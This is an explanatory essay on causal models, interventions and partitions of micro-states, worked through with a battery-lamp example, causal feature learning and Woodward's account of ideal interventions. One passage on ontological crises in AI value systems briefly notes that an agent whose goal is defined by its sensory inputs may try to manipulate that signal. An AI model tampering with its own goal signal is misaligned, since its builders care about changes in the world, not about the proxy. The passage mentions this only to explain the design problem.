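# Which interventions count when states are defined by the effects of interventions

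## States, causal models and interventions

Causal models, which are used by statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers, represent causes and effects by variables and the rules that connect them. In the theory of these models, two detailed states of a system can count as a single state if every intervention on the system has the same effects from either of them. People often merge states in this way of describing things: a physicist reports the temperature of a gas and leaves out the positions of its molecules, and an analyst reports how a district voted and leaves out who voted which way. Each description covers many detailed situations, and the causal test can check when merging them does no harm. The result depends on which interventions the test includes.

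### Micro-states and partitions

A micro-state is a state in the most detailed description in use. For the gas, that description might give the position and velocity of every molecule. For a simple battery lamp, it might specify whether the battery has charge, whether the wire is intact, and whether the factory sticker on the base is green or red, which makes eight micro-states. The lamp also has molecules, but this description leaves them out.

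A partition divides the micro-states into non-overlapping groups, called cells, that together include every micro-state. Sorting the eight lamp states by sticker gives two cells of four, and sorting them by battery and wire together gives four cells of two. One partition is finer than another if it only splits the other's cells, and the other is then coarser. For example, sorting by battery and wire is finer than sorting by battery alone. Neither sorting by battery nor sorting by sticker is finer than the other, because each battery cell overlaps both sticker cells.

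Any variable computed from the micro-state partitions the micro-states, grouping together those that give it the same value. A variable computed from many detailed ones, such as a total or an average, is a macro-variable. Different macro-variables sometimes produce the same partition. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, a paper on the foundations of statistical mechanics, Shalizi and Moore give the example of an ideal gas with a constant number of molecules, where pressure and volume together produce the same partition as temperature and entropy.

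### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable that depends on others in the set, a rule for how it depends on them. The rule can be an equation, such as Light = Battery × Wire for the lamp, where 1 means yes and 0 means no, so the lamp lights only if both Battery and Wire are 1. If the causes only make an effect more or less likely, the rule can be a table of conditional probabilities, which gives the probability of each value of the effect for each combination of values of its direct causes.

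An intervention changes a variable from outside and leaves the model's other mechanisms unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame on the gas level and the igniter, and the meat on the flame. With the knob on high, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. To intervene on the flame, we replace its equation with "Flame = low". In practice, this could mean pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match. The meat now comes out rare. The gas level stays high because the intervention cuts the link from gas to flame and affects only what the flame influences.

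This is a hard intervention: it fixes a variable at a value, regardless of the variable's usual causes. A soft intervention changes the variable's mechanism and need not fix its value. In the encyclopedia's example, experimenters test whether more income keeps parolees from reoffending by paying regular cash to a randomly chosen half. The payments raise income, but savings, job training and help from relatives still influence it. In biology, according to *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024), a perfect gene knockout is a hard intervention and gene silencing is a soft one. Sometimes only a soft intervention is feasible. Nobody can remove every other influence on a patient's blood pressure, according to *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019), but a doctor can alter one of its known causes.

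Some writers use "soft" only for cases like these, in which the variable's original causes still act on it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) use it for any replacement of a mechanism, so fixing a value is the special case in which the new mechanism is a constant. On this wider usage, the replacement may even give a variable a new cause. Suppose a shop assistant recharges the battery of every lamp with a green sticker and leaves the others alone. The state of the battery now depends on the sticker, which it did not do in the factory.

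### Seeing and setting

Of 100 lamps with a green sticker, 80 light, and of 100 with a red sticker, 40 do. A buyer who cannot open the casing does better to pick green. If someone swaps the stickers, the same lamps still light. Green stickers were more common on working lamps because of some earlier cause. Perhaps the factory has two assembly lines, each with its own sticker color, and one of them produces fewer lamps with flat batteries or broken wires.

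The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes seeing a sticker on a lamp from putting one there. P(light | sticker = green) is the probability that a lamp lights given that someone has seen a green sticker on it. Here it is 0.8, compared with 0.4 for red. P(light | do(sticker = green)) is the probability that a lamp lights after someone has put a green sticker on it, regardless of where the lamp came from. If someone puts green stickers on all 200 lamps, 120 light, so this probability is 0.6. It is also 0.6 if they put red stickers on all 200.

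The figures 80 and 40 would not have been enough to work this out, because a lamp of another design could have produced the same figures. If its green stickers were metal foil that bridged a gap in the circuit, swapping the stickers would move the light with them. As *Reasoning about Causality in Games* points out, statistical models that record only correlations are in general insufficient for questions about interventions, so a causal model or an experiment is needed.

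This difference matters when deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cheryl, who has an occasional potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and, separately, likely to get a migraine. On the encyclopedia's numbers, she has a migraine on about 65 per cent of the days when she eats a banana and on about 12 per cent of the days when she does not. But if she intervenes, the probability of a migraine is 26 per cent whether she makes herself eat a banana or abstain, so abstaining would not lower her risk despite the correlation.

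The same contrast yields two ways of grouping states. The observational partition groups micro-states that give the same predictions when nobody intervenes. For a person who can see nothing but stickers, it keeps green and red apart. A partition by the effects of changing the sticker puts them together. Prediction needs the sticker and intervention does not. (Someone who could look inside the lamp would not need it for prediction either, since battery and wire settle the matter.)

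Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, worked this out for images. In their example, an image may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, and an observer may or may not respond to it. Horizontal bars make the response more likely. Vertical bars do not, but a hidden factor that adds a vertical bar to the image also makes the response more likely by another route, just as the assembly line is a common cause of the sticker and the light. Two images share a cell of the observational partition if the response is equally probable when each occurs without intervention. They share a cell of what the paper calls the causal partition if the response is equally probable when someone changes the pixels to produce them. The observational partition therefore distinguishes images by whether they contain a vertical bar, but the causal partition does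 not.

The paper's main theorem generalises the example. It assumes that the response comes after the image and that a manipulation changes only the pixels. Under these assumptions, the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one, in the technical sense that exceptions require probabilities that balance exactly. The paper includes examples of such exceptions. Prediction therefore usually requires at least as many distinctions as intervention does. The causal partition also depends on the outcome of interest. Moving a barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather, but it may well change whether somebody packs an umbrella.

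### Why anyone wants the smallest adequate set of states

One reason to group micro-states into coarser states is economy. Shalizi and Moore estimate that the complete micro-state of a cubic centimetre of argon takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits to write down. At fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, the only macro-variable that still fluctuates is the internal energy, which takes 33.3 bits. Putting every micro-state into one cell would make the description shorter still, but it would be useless, because the only prediction it allows, that the system will stay in that cell, is always true. The useful partition is the coarsest one that keeps everything relevant. Shalizi and Moore show that, for prediction, exactly one such partition exists once someone has chosen which quantities to observe. The counterpart for interventions is the interventional quotient, the coarsest partition that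 preserves how every intervention in a chosen set affects the chosen outcomes.

The other reason concerns goals. Suppose a programmer gives an artificial agent a utility function, which assigns each state of the world a number for how good it is. These states come from the agent's ontology, the set of states and variables its world model uses. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens when the agent finds a better model. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by how atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, so the goal no longer refers to anything in its model. Until someone or something restates the goal in the new terms, the agent cannot tell which outcomes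 to aim for.

De Blanc considers defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes, but finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about changes in the world. A signal inside the agent is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Starting with a goal about whatever is physically fundamental would not help either, since people do not have goals of that sort. *Embedded Agency* (2019) remarks that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, the ones with tables and chairs in them.

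States defined by the effects of interventions seem to give different world models common ground. Two models can disagree about what heat is and still agree that lighting the stove will make the kettle boil. If both correctly predict the effects of the same interventions, both must draw the distinctions that matter to those effects, though each may also draw distinctions that the other lacks. The coarsest adequate partition can then be recovered from either model, and a utility function defined on its cells would carry over from one to the other. De Blanc's method of translation goes some way in this direction, since it matches old and new states partly by how the agent's actions change them.

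A similar hope, without interventions, motivates a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about what they can observe but explain them by different hidden variables. Alice's hidden variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when hers meets two conditions: it accounts for all the dependence between two parts of what the agents observe, and each part alone is enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of the gas. Either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one chunk carry no information about the other. Such a variable is also the smallest that accounts for the dependence, so here too the minimal variable is translatable. But the theorem assumes that the agents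 agree about predictions. Two agents can agree that 80 in 100 green lamps light, and 40 in 100 red ones, and still disagree about whether swapping the stickers would matter, which is a serious disagreement if the goal has to guide action.

### The effects of which interventions?

Grouping states by their effects requires a list of interventions, and the same lamps are grouped differently under different lists. If we only look at whether the lamp lights, the eight micro-states fall into two cells: the two with a charged battery and an intact wire, and the other six. If we add the intervention of charging the battery, some dark lamps light and others stay dark because their wires are broken, so the six split and there are three cells. If we also add the shop assistant who recharges only the lamps with green stickers, a lamp with a flat battery and a good wire will light after her visit if its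 sticker is green and stay dark if it is red. The sticker, which made no difference before, now separates two states.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, make the list of allowed interventions part of the causal model, alongside the variables and the equations. One of their examples has 99 voters in three groups of 33 and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. Members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way, so a coarser model can replace the 99 votes with three group totals. This works because the list contains only interventions on the advertisements. If it also included setting voter 3's vote, it would be unclear what that intervention corresponds to in the coarser model, where voter 3's vote appears only as part of a total that also depends on 32 other people.

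Beckers and Halpern describe the listed interventions as those "that we care about for some reason or other", for example those under our control. This is a fair description of practice, and it may be enough for an election study. It is much less satisfactory when the resulting states are supposed to be neutral between two models, or to fix what an agent's goal refers to, because a different list can give different states, and the lamp example shows that the equations don't determine which list is right.

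## How the chosen interventions determine the states

### When two states count as one

Let I be an intervention set, Y the outcome of interest, and s and s′ two micro-states. The two micro-states are equivalent under I, for the outcome Y, when

P(Y | s, do(i)) = P(Y | s′, do(i)) for every i in I.

The left side gives the probability of each value of Y if the system starts in s and someone carries out the intervention i. The right side gives the corresponding probabilities for a system that starts in s′. A single intervention that gives different probabilities for the two states is enough to separate them.

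In this formula, s is the state just before the intervention. In Pearl's notation, by contrast, any condition listed alongside do(...) usually holds after the intervention. On that reading, P(light | battery flat, do(battery charged)) makes no sense, since the battery cannot be flat once someone has charged it. A model can avoid the problem by using separate variables for the battery at the start and the battery later. An intervention may also consist of several steps, such as fitting a new battery and then pressing the switch.

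Because the test requires exact equality, it defines an equivalence relation. Every state matches itself, matching works in both directions, and if s matches s′ and s′ matches s″, then s matches s″. Any relation with these properties divides the micro-states into non-overlapping cells. The cells are the interventionally minimal states, and together they make up the interventional quotient. (Mathematicians use "quotient" for what is left of a set once they treat equivalent members as one.)

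The quotient is the coarsest partition that keeps the effects. Suppose that knowing a system's cell in a partition is enough to predict the outcome of every intervention in I. Then every intervention in I has the same effect on any two micro-states in the same cell, so they are equivalent and share a cell of the quotient. Every such partition is therefore either the quotient itself or a finer one.

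### Four states of a lamp

If we ignore the stickers for now and describe the battery lamp only by its battery and wire, it has four micro-states. The table shows what happens when someone does one of three things to the lamp and then presses the switch. Leaving the lamp alone counts as an intervention that changes nothing.

| Battery | Wire | Leave alone | Replace the battery | Repair the wire |
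|---|---|---|---|---|
| charged | intact | lights | lights | lights |
| charged | broken | dark | dark | lights |
| flat | intact | dark | lights | dark |
| flat | broken | dark | dark | dark |

If the intervention set contains only "leave alone", there are two cells, one with the working lamp and one with the three dark lamps. Adding "replace the battery" makes three cells, as it did for the lamps with stickers. One of these contains both lamps with a broken wire, whether or not their batteries work.

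If we add "repair the wire" instead, there are again three cells, but now the lamp with a charged battery and a broken wire has its own cell, and the two lamps with flat batteries share one. With all three interventions in the set, each micro-state has its own cell.

Neither three-cell partition is finer than the other. The two lamps with flat batteries are in different cells when new batteries are on the list, and in the same cell when wire repairs are. The reverse is true of the two lamps with broken wires. So someone with spare batteries but no soldering iron and someone with a soldering iron but no batteries can agree about every fact in the table and still sort the lamps into different states.

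### Why a longer list can only split cells

In the lamp example, adding interventions could split cells but never merge them, and this holds in general. Let J be an intervention set that contains every intervention in I. If two micro-states are equivalent under J, they give the same results for every intervention in J, and so for every intervention in I. They are therefore equivalent under I as well. This means every cell under J lies inside a cell under I, so the partition under J is either finer than the partition under I or the same.

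Adding an intervention splits no cells exactly when all the states within each existing cell respond to it in the same way, so that its result follows from the results of the interventions already on the list. "Remove the battery" never splits a cell, because it leaves every lamp dark. "Replace the battery and repair the wire" never splits one either, because it makes every lamp light, although either repair alone can split a cell.

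Whether an intervention matters depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the list contains "replace the battery", "repair the wire" and "leave alone". A lamp lights when left alone exactly when it lights after each of the other two interventions, so "leave alone" adds nothing. But if the list contains only "replace the battery" and "leave alone", dropping "leave alone" merges the working lamp with one that has a flat battery and an intact wire, because both light once they have a new battery.

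The partition for a combined list follows from the partitions for its parts, because two states share a cell only if they share one under each part. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) calls this combination the product of the partitions, the coarsest one that is finer than both. The owner of the batteries and the owner of the soldering iron can each recover their own three cells by merging cells of the four-cell partition. Two people with different lists can therefore always find a common description by pooling their lists, but each then keeps distinctions that make no difference to anything on their own list.

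### Probing a state and setting it

In the lamp table, the lamp is already in some state, someone does something to it, and the result depends on the state it was in. This is probing. When Chalupka and colleagues grouped images by their effects, they used interventions for a different purpose, which is setting. Their notation for changing the pixels to produce the image x is man(x). Two images x and x′ share a cell of the causal partition when

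P(Y | man(x)) = P(Y | man(x′)).

Here the intervention produces the state we want to classify. The same physical act can probe one state and produce another. Putting a green sticker on a lamp probes the condition of its battery and wire, but it produces the state of having a green sticker.

Losing an intervention also has different consequences in the two cases. Without "replace the battery", some lamps that were in separate cells end up in the same cell. But if nobody can produce the image x, there are no results of man(x) to compare, so x belongs to no cell of the causal partition unless a causal model supplies the missing results.

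We need to compare both kinds of test with the observational partition. Suppose the factory with the green and red stickers adds a third assembly line with blue ones, and each line has made 100 lamps. On the green line, 10 lamps have a flat battery and 10 have a broken wire. On the red line, 60 have a flat battery, and on the blue line, 60 have a broken wire. No lamp has both faults, and the buyer can see only the sticker.

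| Sticker | Light when left alone | Light with a new battery | Light if all 300 lamps get this sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 160 of 300 |
| red | 40 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 160 of 300 |
| blue | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 160 of 300 |

The observational partition has two cells, because red and blue stickers predict the same thing. Setting the sticker gives one cell, since the lamps light just as often whichever sticker they receive. Probing gives three cells when the list of interventions includes "leave alone" and "replace the battery".

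The reason lies in the hidden factor, here the assembly line. Write h for its values and x for the sticker:

P(Y | x) = Σₕ P(Y | x, h) P(h | x)

P(Y | man(x)) = Σₕ P(Y | x, h) P(h)

The formulas differ only in the last term. When a buyer sees a blue sticker, the lamp must have come from the blue line, so the term is P(h | x). If someone puts the sticker on, the lamp may have come from any line, so the term is P(h). Setting the sticker removes any information it carried about the lamp's origin, and usually also removes the distinctions that depended on that information.

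Replacing the battery leaves the lamp's factory sticker in place and reveals something more about where the lamp came from. If "leave alone" is on the list of interventions, the observational partition is the quotient for that one intervention, and by the proof above, adding interventions can only split it. If "leave alone" isn't on the list, the resulting partition may not refine the observational one. For example, with "replace the battery" as the only intervention, the four-state lamp has two cells, one for each condition of the wire, and this partition is neither finer nor coarser than the one into working and dark lamps.

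Intervening and observing give the same states if the micro-states include every common cause of the state and the outcome. In the four-state lamp, only the battery and the wire affect the light, so setting them gives the same two cells as observing them.

### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

The claim about probing has no exceptions, but the claim that setting gives a coarser partition than observation does. One exception is the lamp with green foil stickers, which bridge a broken wire. The green and red lines each have 100 lamps, 60 of them with a charged battery. Of those 60, only 20 have an intact wire on the green line, while all 60 do on the red line. A buyer finds that 60 in 100 lamps light whichever color the sticker is, so the observational partition has a single cell. But 120 lamps light if all 200 are given green stickers, and only 80 light if all are given red ones, so setting the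 color separates two states that observation merges.

This takes a coincidence, because the benefit of the foil must exactly offset the bad wires of the green line. If 61 of that line's lamps had a charged battery instead of 60, the buyer would see a difference between the colors. Chalupka and colleagues' Causal Coarsening Theorem makes this idea precise, and Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) restate it in its corrected form in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*. The theorem holds fixed a causal partition and what they call the confounding partition, which groups micro-states that are equally likely given each value of the hidden factor. Among all the joint probability distributions that fit both, those whose causal partition is not a coarsening of the observational partition have Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions,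 and a line drawn on a square has measure zero because it has no area.

The proof considers the states in pairs. Two states with different causal effects can give the same prediction only if the probabilities solve a particular polynomial equation. Unless such an equation is true of all numbers, its solutions have measure zero. Finitely many states form finitely many pairs, and the union of finitely many sets of measure zero also has measure zero.

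The original version mistakenly fixed the observational partition instead. In nearly all distributions where two given images predict the response equally, they do so because their different effects and different backgrounds happen to cancel, as with the foil lamp. The corrected version starts from states that share a cell for a structural reason, because the mechanism is the same for both, but it gives no reason to expect such states to exist. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, acknowledge that the exact equalities behind any useful macro-variable are a measure-zero event. On their view, scientists who talk about macro-variables must be presupposing that the equalities hold at least approximately.

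Cases of measure zero can still happen. A hospital that gives the stronger drug to sicker patients, and adjusts the doses until both groups recover about equally often, deliberately creates a near-balance. With a few hundred patients, nobody could tell it from an exact one. The theorem also excludes feedback, in which the outcome affects its cause.

Even when the observational and causal partitions coincide, the probabilities of their cells can differ. Chalupka and colleagues give the example of an image that is either all black or all white and shares a hidden cause with the response. Both partitions usually have two cells, black and white, but the response is less likely when someone produces a black image than when a black image is merely observed. Finding the causal probabilities therefore still requires an experiment on each cell, even when the cells are known.

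### Finding the cells by experiment

The theorem reduces the number of experiments needed. In the example with horizontal and vertical bars, the response never occurs when the image has neither bar. It occurs about a third of the time with only a vertical bar, two thirds of the time with only a horizontal bar, and always with both, so the observational partition has four cells. The hidden factor that adds vertical bars is present half the time, and this remains true when someone produces the image, whatever it shows. The response then has probability 1/6 (the average of 0 and 1/3) without a horizontal bar and 5/6 (the average of 2/3 and 1) with one.

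An experimenter who did not know this would learn the four observational cells from recorded data, pick one image from each, produce it repeatedly and measure the response. If the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one, each result holds for every image in that cell, so four experiments replace thousands. The experimenter then merges cells with equal results. Chalupka and colleagues call this approach causal feature learning.

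They tested it on simulated images of this kind. After labelling the recorded images as described, they trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, to predict an image's causal cell. They then used the network to look for the smallest change to an image that would switch its effect, such as removing a horizontal bar, and checked each change against the simulator. In the first round, almost 40 per cent of the changes failed to switch the effect. They added the altered images, with their true effects, to the training data and repeated the process. After twenty rounds, about 6 per cent failed, and the network had learned not to alter vertical bars.

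The initial failures seem to come from the network's predictions for altered images that were unlike any in the recorded data. The four experiments determine the effects of every image in the observational cells, but a learner also has to find the boundaries of those cells, which took many more experiments.

The El Niño study applied the method to real data, 13,140 pairs of maps of the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014. Each pair showed one week's average west-to-east wind and average sea surface temperature. The algorithm sorted the wind maps and the temperature maps into four cells each, without any record of when El Niño had occurred. In one of the temperature cells, about three quarters of the maps met the usual threshold for El Niño, a sea surface at least 0.5°C warmer than normal in a particular region. That cell occurred only when the wind near the equator was unusually westerly,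 and it occurred in a quarter of those cases.

This is a striking result for grouping states by what they predict, but it is weaker evidence for grouping them by their effects, because nobody intervened on the wind. Ocean temperature also changes the wind, and the theorem excludes this kind of feedback. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge both points and suggest running the interventions in a detailed climate model.

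### The choice of outcome

So far the outcome has been fixed, but the cells depend on it as much as on the interventions. Like a longer list of interventions, a more detailed outcome can split cells but never merge them. If one outcome is a function of another, as "warm or cold" is a function of temperature, then two states that agree on the probability of every temperature must also agree on the probability of "warm".

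In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, the outcome was the activity of 100 simulated neurons. A horizontal bar in an image made half of them fire together in a pulse, and a vertical bar made the same half fire in a rhythm of 30 beats a second, each with probability 0.8. The other half did not respond to the image but sometimes had a rhythm of their own. From 10,000 images, 2,500 for each combination of bars, the algorithm recovered four classes of images and four of neural activity. It did not split classes by the rhythm of the unresponsive half, because no image changed the probability of that rhythm.

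If we only care about the pulse, there are two cells of images, those with a horizontal bar and those without. If we only care about the rhythm, there are also two, divided by whether the image has a vertical bar. The product of these partitions is the four-cell partition, because the two mechanisms work independently. Chalupka and colleagues show that almost no system decomposes this way, so when one does, it is good evidence of separate mechanisms.

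Two states can look the same if we study outcomes one at a time. Suppose a lamp has two bulbs. In one state, switching it on lights exactly one bulb, and each is equally likely. In another, it lights both or neither, with equal probability. Each bulb taken alone lights half the time in both states. The difference matters to someone who wants to read by the lamp, but it only appears if the outcome covers both bulbs jointly.

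Huang and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes on a continuous scale by dividing the scale into bins and comparing the probability of each bin. The states therefore also depend on how the researcher chooses the bins. If the outcome is income, for example, a policy that makes people slightly richer without moving anyone into a different bin counts as having no effect.

### Too few interventions and too many

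If the intervention set is empty, no future outcomes are used to distinguish states, so all states fall into one cell. A set containing only "leave alone" instead gives the observational partition.

At the other extreme, suppose the interventions include "leave alone" and the outcome is the complete micro-state immediately after the intervention. Any two different micro-states then have different outcomes under "leave alone", so each gets its own cell and defining states this way simplifies nothing.

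A single yes-or-no outcome can also put every micro-state in its own cell if the list of interventions is rich enough. Suppose the outcome is whether the eight-state lamp with its stickers lights. If the list contains every hard intervention on the battery, the wire and the sticker, there are four cells, because the sticker doesn't affect the light. But soft interventions can make the battery depend on the sticker, as the shop assistant's did. For any two micro-states s and s′, some intervention of this general kind makes the lamp light if it was in s and stay dark if it was in s′. If the list includes all of these, every micro-state has its own cell, even though the sticker still plays no part in the lamp's circuit.

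So allowing "all interventions" still requires a choice, since it is unclear which kinds "all" covers. One reason to exclude conditional rules is that the distinction between s and s′ comes from the person applying the rule, not from the lamp. It therefore seems reasonable to allow only interventions that do the same thing to every micro-state. But people usually look at a lamp before deciding what to do with it, which means they are following a conditional rule. The restriction would exclude these ordinary interventions.

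### Effects that are only approximately equal

Measured probabilities are practically never equal, so in applications we have to decide how much the effects of two equivalent states may differ. The obvious rule, a fixed tolerance of, say, 0.05, does not give an equivalence relation. Suppose that after some intervention the outcome has probability 0.50 from state a, 0.54 from state b and 0.58 from state c. Then a matches b and b matches c, but a and c differ by 0.08. We could group a with b, or b with c, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either, so there is no longer a unique coarsest partition.

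The El Niño researchers ran into this when they checked their method by shuffling the weeks so that the wind could no longer predict the temperature. They still asked the algorithm for four wind cells and four temperature cells. All four wind cells correctly made the same predictions, to within a couple of hundredths. Two of the temperature cells had probabilities of about 0.25 and 0.27 whatever the wind. Their rule groups outcomes that are equally likely under every cause, so there were three or four temperature states depending on whether 0.25 and 0.27 are close enough to count as equal.

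The proof about longer lists also fails, because adding an intervention can merge states that were separate. Let a, b and c be as before, and suppose we have grouped a with b and left c alone. Now add an intervention after which the outcome has probability 0.1 from a and 0.9 from both b and c. States a and b no longer match, while b and c match on both interventions, so the natural grouping is now b with c.

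Fixed bins restore the equivalence relation. If probabilities from 0.50 up to 0.55 count as the same, as do those from 0.55 up to 0.60, the cells are well defined and adding interventions can only split them. The drawback is that 0.549 is grouped with 0.501 but not with 0.551. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) proposes an alternative criterion that uses the agent's utilities.

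Huang and colleagues relax the requirement in another way. They ask that the average effect over any sizeable part of a cell be close to the average over the whole cell, and use a result from graph theory to show that such partitions exist. This does not show that the partitions are unique. A single micro-state is not a sizeable part of a large cell, so its effect may be far from that of the rest. This hardly matters for a survey of voters, but it might for a description of a power station in which one rare state leads to an explosion.

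The loss of uniqueness is a more serious problem if two world models must arrive at the same states independently. Even with the same intervention set, outcome and rule for drawing bins, they may assign a state to different cells because one estimates a probability at 0.549 and the other at 0.551.

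## Woodward's ideal interventions, and which possible ones qualify

One principled way to choose an intervention set is to first define what counts as an intervention. The philosopher James Woodward made the best-known proposal. On his account, saying that X causes Y means, roughly, that some intervention on X would change Y. This only works if the change in Y comes from the change in X and nothing else, so he places strict conditions on the intervention. A change that meets them is called an ideal intervention.

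### Four conditions

Woodward represents an intervention by a variable of its own, I, such as whether a doctor gives a patient a drug. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, quotes the definition from Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Slightly simplified, I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if and only if:

1. I causes X.
2. For some values of I, X depends on I alone and no longer on its other causes.
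3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts by a path that does not go through X.

An intervention on X happens when I takes a value that gives X a definite value.

Suppose researchers want to know whether lower blood pressure (X) prevents strokes (Y), and they hand out a drug (I). If nobody takes it, I does not cause X. If the drug only slightly changes blood pressure, which still varies with diet and stress, X does not depend on I alone. If the drug also stops blood from clotting, it may prevent strokes by a path that bypasses blood pressure. If doctors give it mainly to their healthier patients, those patients will have fewer strokes even if the drug does nothing, because I is correlated with better health, which is another cause of Y.

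Woodward requires that X depend on I alone, which excludes soft interventions such as the cash payments to parolees. This also excludes the visits of the shop assistant who recharges only the lamps with green stickers, because the other lamps keep whatever charge they had. If the list includes only Woodward's interventions, her visits can no longer distinguish lamps by their stickers.

Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, also describes a more permissive notion, developed by Eberhardt and Scheines, which allows soft interventions as long as they are uncorrelated with X's other causes. The payments to parolees pass this test because they go to a randomly chosen half of them. The shop assistant's recharging fails it if the sticker indicates the assembly line, and therefore the state of the battery.

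None of the four conditions mentions people. Menzies and Price had earlier tied causation to what a free agent could bring about, but a free act can violate Woodward's conditions. For example, an experimenter may read the atmospheric pressure and freely choose to set a barometer's needle to match it. Storms will then follow low readings, although the needle does not cause them. An event without human involvement can also be an intervention if it has the right causal history, and scientists call such events natural experiments. Because the conditions use causal terms, applying them requires causal knowledge, but Woodward argues that it does not require knowing whether X causes Y.

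The independence requirement is needed in addition to the ban on side routes because I and another cause of Y could be correlated by coincidence. The experiment would then be misleading even though no causal route connects them. A longer list of forbidden routes could cover most correlations, since most have some causal explanation, but Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, rejects the principle that every correlation has one.

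### An action with a side effect

Suppose the wire in the battery lamp can be sound, frayed or broken, and a frayed wire conducts until a knock to the lamp breaks it. A careful technician replaces the battery without disturbing anything else, but a rough one replaces it while also knocking the casing. The table shows whether the lamp lights when someone presses the switch afterwards.

| Battery | Wire | Leave alone | Replace the battery carefully | Replace the battery roughly |
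|---|---|---|---|---|
| charged | sound | lights | lights | lights |
| charged | frayed | lights | lights | dark |
| charged | broken | dark | dark | dark |
| flat | sound | dark | lights | lights |
| flat | frayed | dark | lights | dark |
| flat | broken | dark | dark | dark |

If the list contains only "leave alone" and careful replacement, the lamps fall into three cells, and each lamp with a frayed wire shares a cell with one whose wire is sound. Adding rough replacement gives five cells, and only the two lamps with broken wires still share one.

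Rough replacement is not an ideal intervention on the battery with respect to the light, because it also affects the light through the wire. If we exclude it, the five cells become three again. Excluding it is right for Woodward's purpose, since someone who watched lamps with frayed wires go dark after rough replacement could wrongly conclude that new batteries put lamps out. But frayed wires are as real as flat batteries, and a shop whose only technician is rough has good reason to keep track of them.

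A model can recover the distinction between frayed and sound wires if it has a variable for whether someone has knocked the lamp. Knocking the lamp is an ideal intervention on that variable, and replacing the battery carefully and then knocking the lamp has the same results as replacing it roughly. Whether ideal interventions can draw the distinction therefore depends on which variables the model contains.

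The list also depends on the outcome, because the conditions mention Y. Suppose even careful replacement scratches the casing. The scratch doesn't affect the light, so the replacement is still clean with respect to the light. But if the outcome also includes the condition of the casing, the replacement affects part of the outcome by a path that bypasses the battery, so it comes off the list. Only "leave alone" remains, and the three cells become two. A more detailed outcome can therefore merge cells as well as split them.

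### Moving the moon

Woodward's definition of causation requires a *possible* intervention on X, and "possible" can mean several things. An intervention is feasible if somebody can carry it out with present means. It is physically possible if the laws of nature permit it, whether or not anyone can do it. It is conceptually coherent if we can describe it without contradiction and work out what would follow, even if the laws of nature rule it out. The difference matters for the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides, which hardly anyone doubts.

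Moving the moon is not feasible for us, but a large enough body passing nearby would move it without breaking any physical law. That body would also pull on the oceans, so it would affect the tides directly as well as through the moon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every physically possible way of moving the moon may have a side effect like this. If so, no ideal intervention on the moon's position with respect to the tides is physically possible.

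An intervention that changes only the moon's position is still coherent. We can use Newton's theory to calculate what the tides would be if the moon were somewhere else and everything else stayed the same. The force that raises tides falls with the cube of the moon's distance, so at half the present distance it would be eight times as strong. For Woodward, this is enough to make it true that the moon's position affects the tides.

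He is this liberal because the stricter readings make causation depend on irrelevant things. If only feasible interventions counted, friction between continental plates could not have caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, and nothing could have caused anything in the very early universe, when it was too hot for atoms or people to exist. Requiring only that interventions be physically possible removes the dependence on people. But whether the moon moves the tides would then depend on whether some passing body could move the moon without itself disturbing the sea, which seems irrelevant.

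Woodward's test for a possible intervention is whether we have a well-grounded theory with which we can reliably work out what would happen. Physicists already reason this way when they calculate how a system would respond to a blow that delivers its whole impulse in an instant, which presumably no real blow does.

The liberal reading also lets Woodward answer an objection from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. She objects that his account withholds the concept of cause from situations whose only relevant difference is that our test does not apply to them. He replies that a causal claim is about what would happen under an intervention, so it can be true even if no one can intervene, and purely observational data can confirm it.

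Other critics think that so weak a requirement adds nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, Reutlinger (2012) argues that we may as well suppose that a small miracle gives X a new value and then calculate what happens to Y. Glynn (2013) makes a similar proposal. Both proposals use the small miracles from David Lewis's theory of what would have happened if things had been different.

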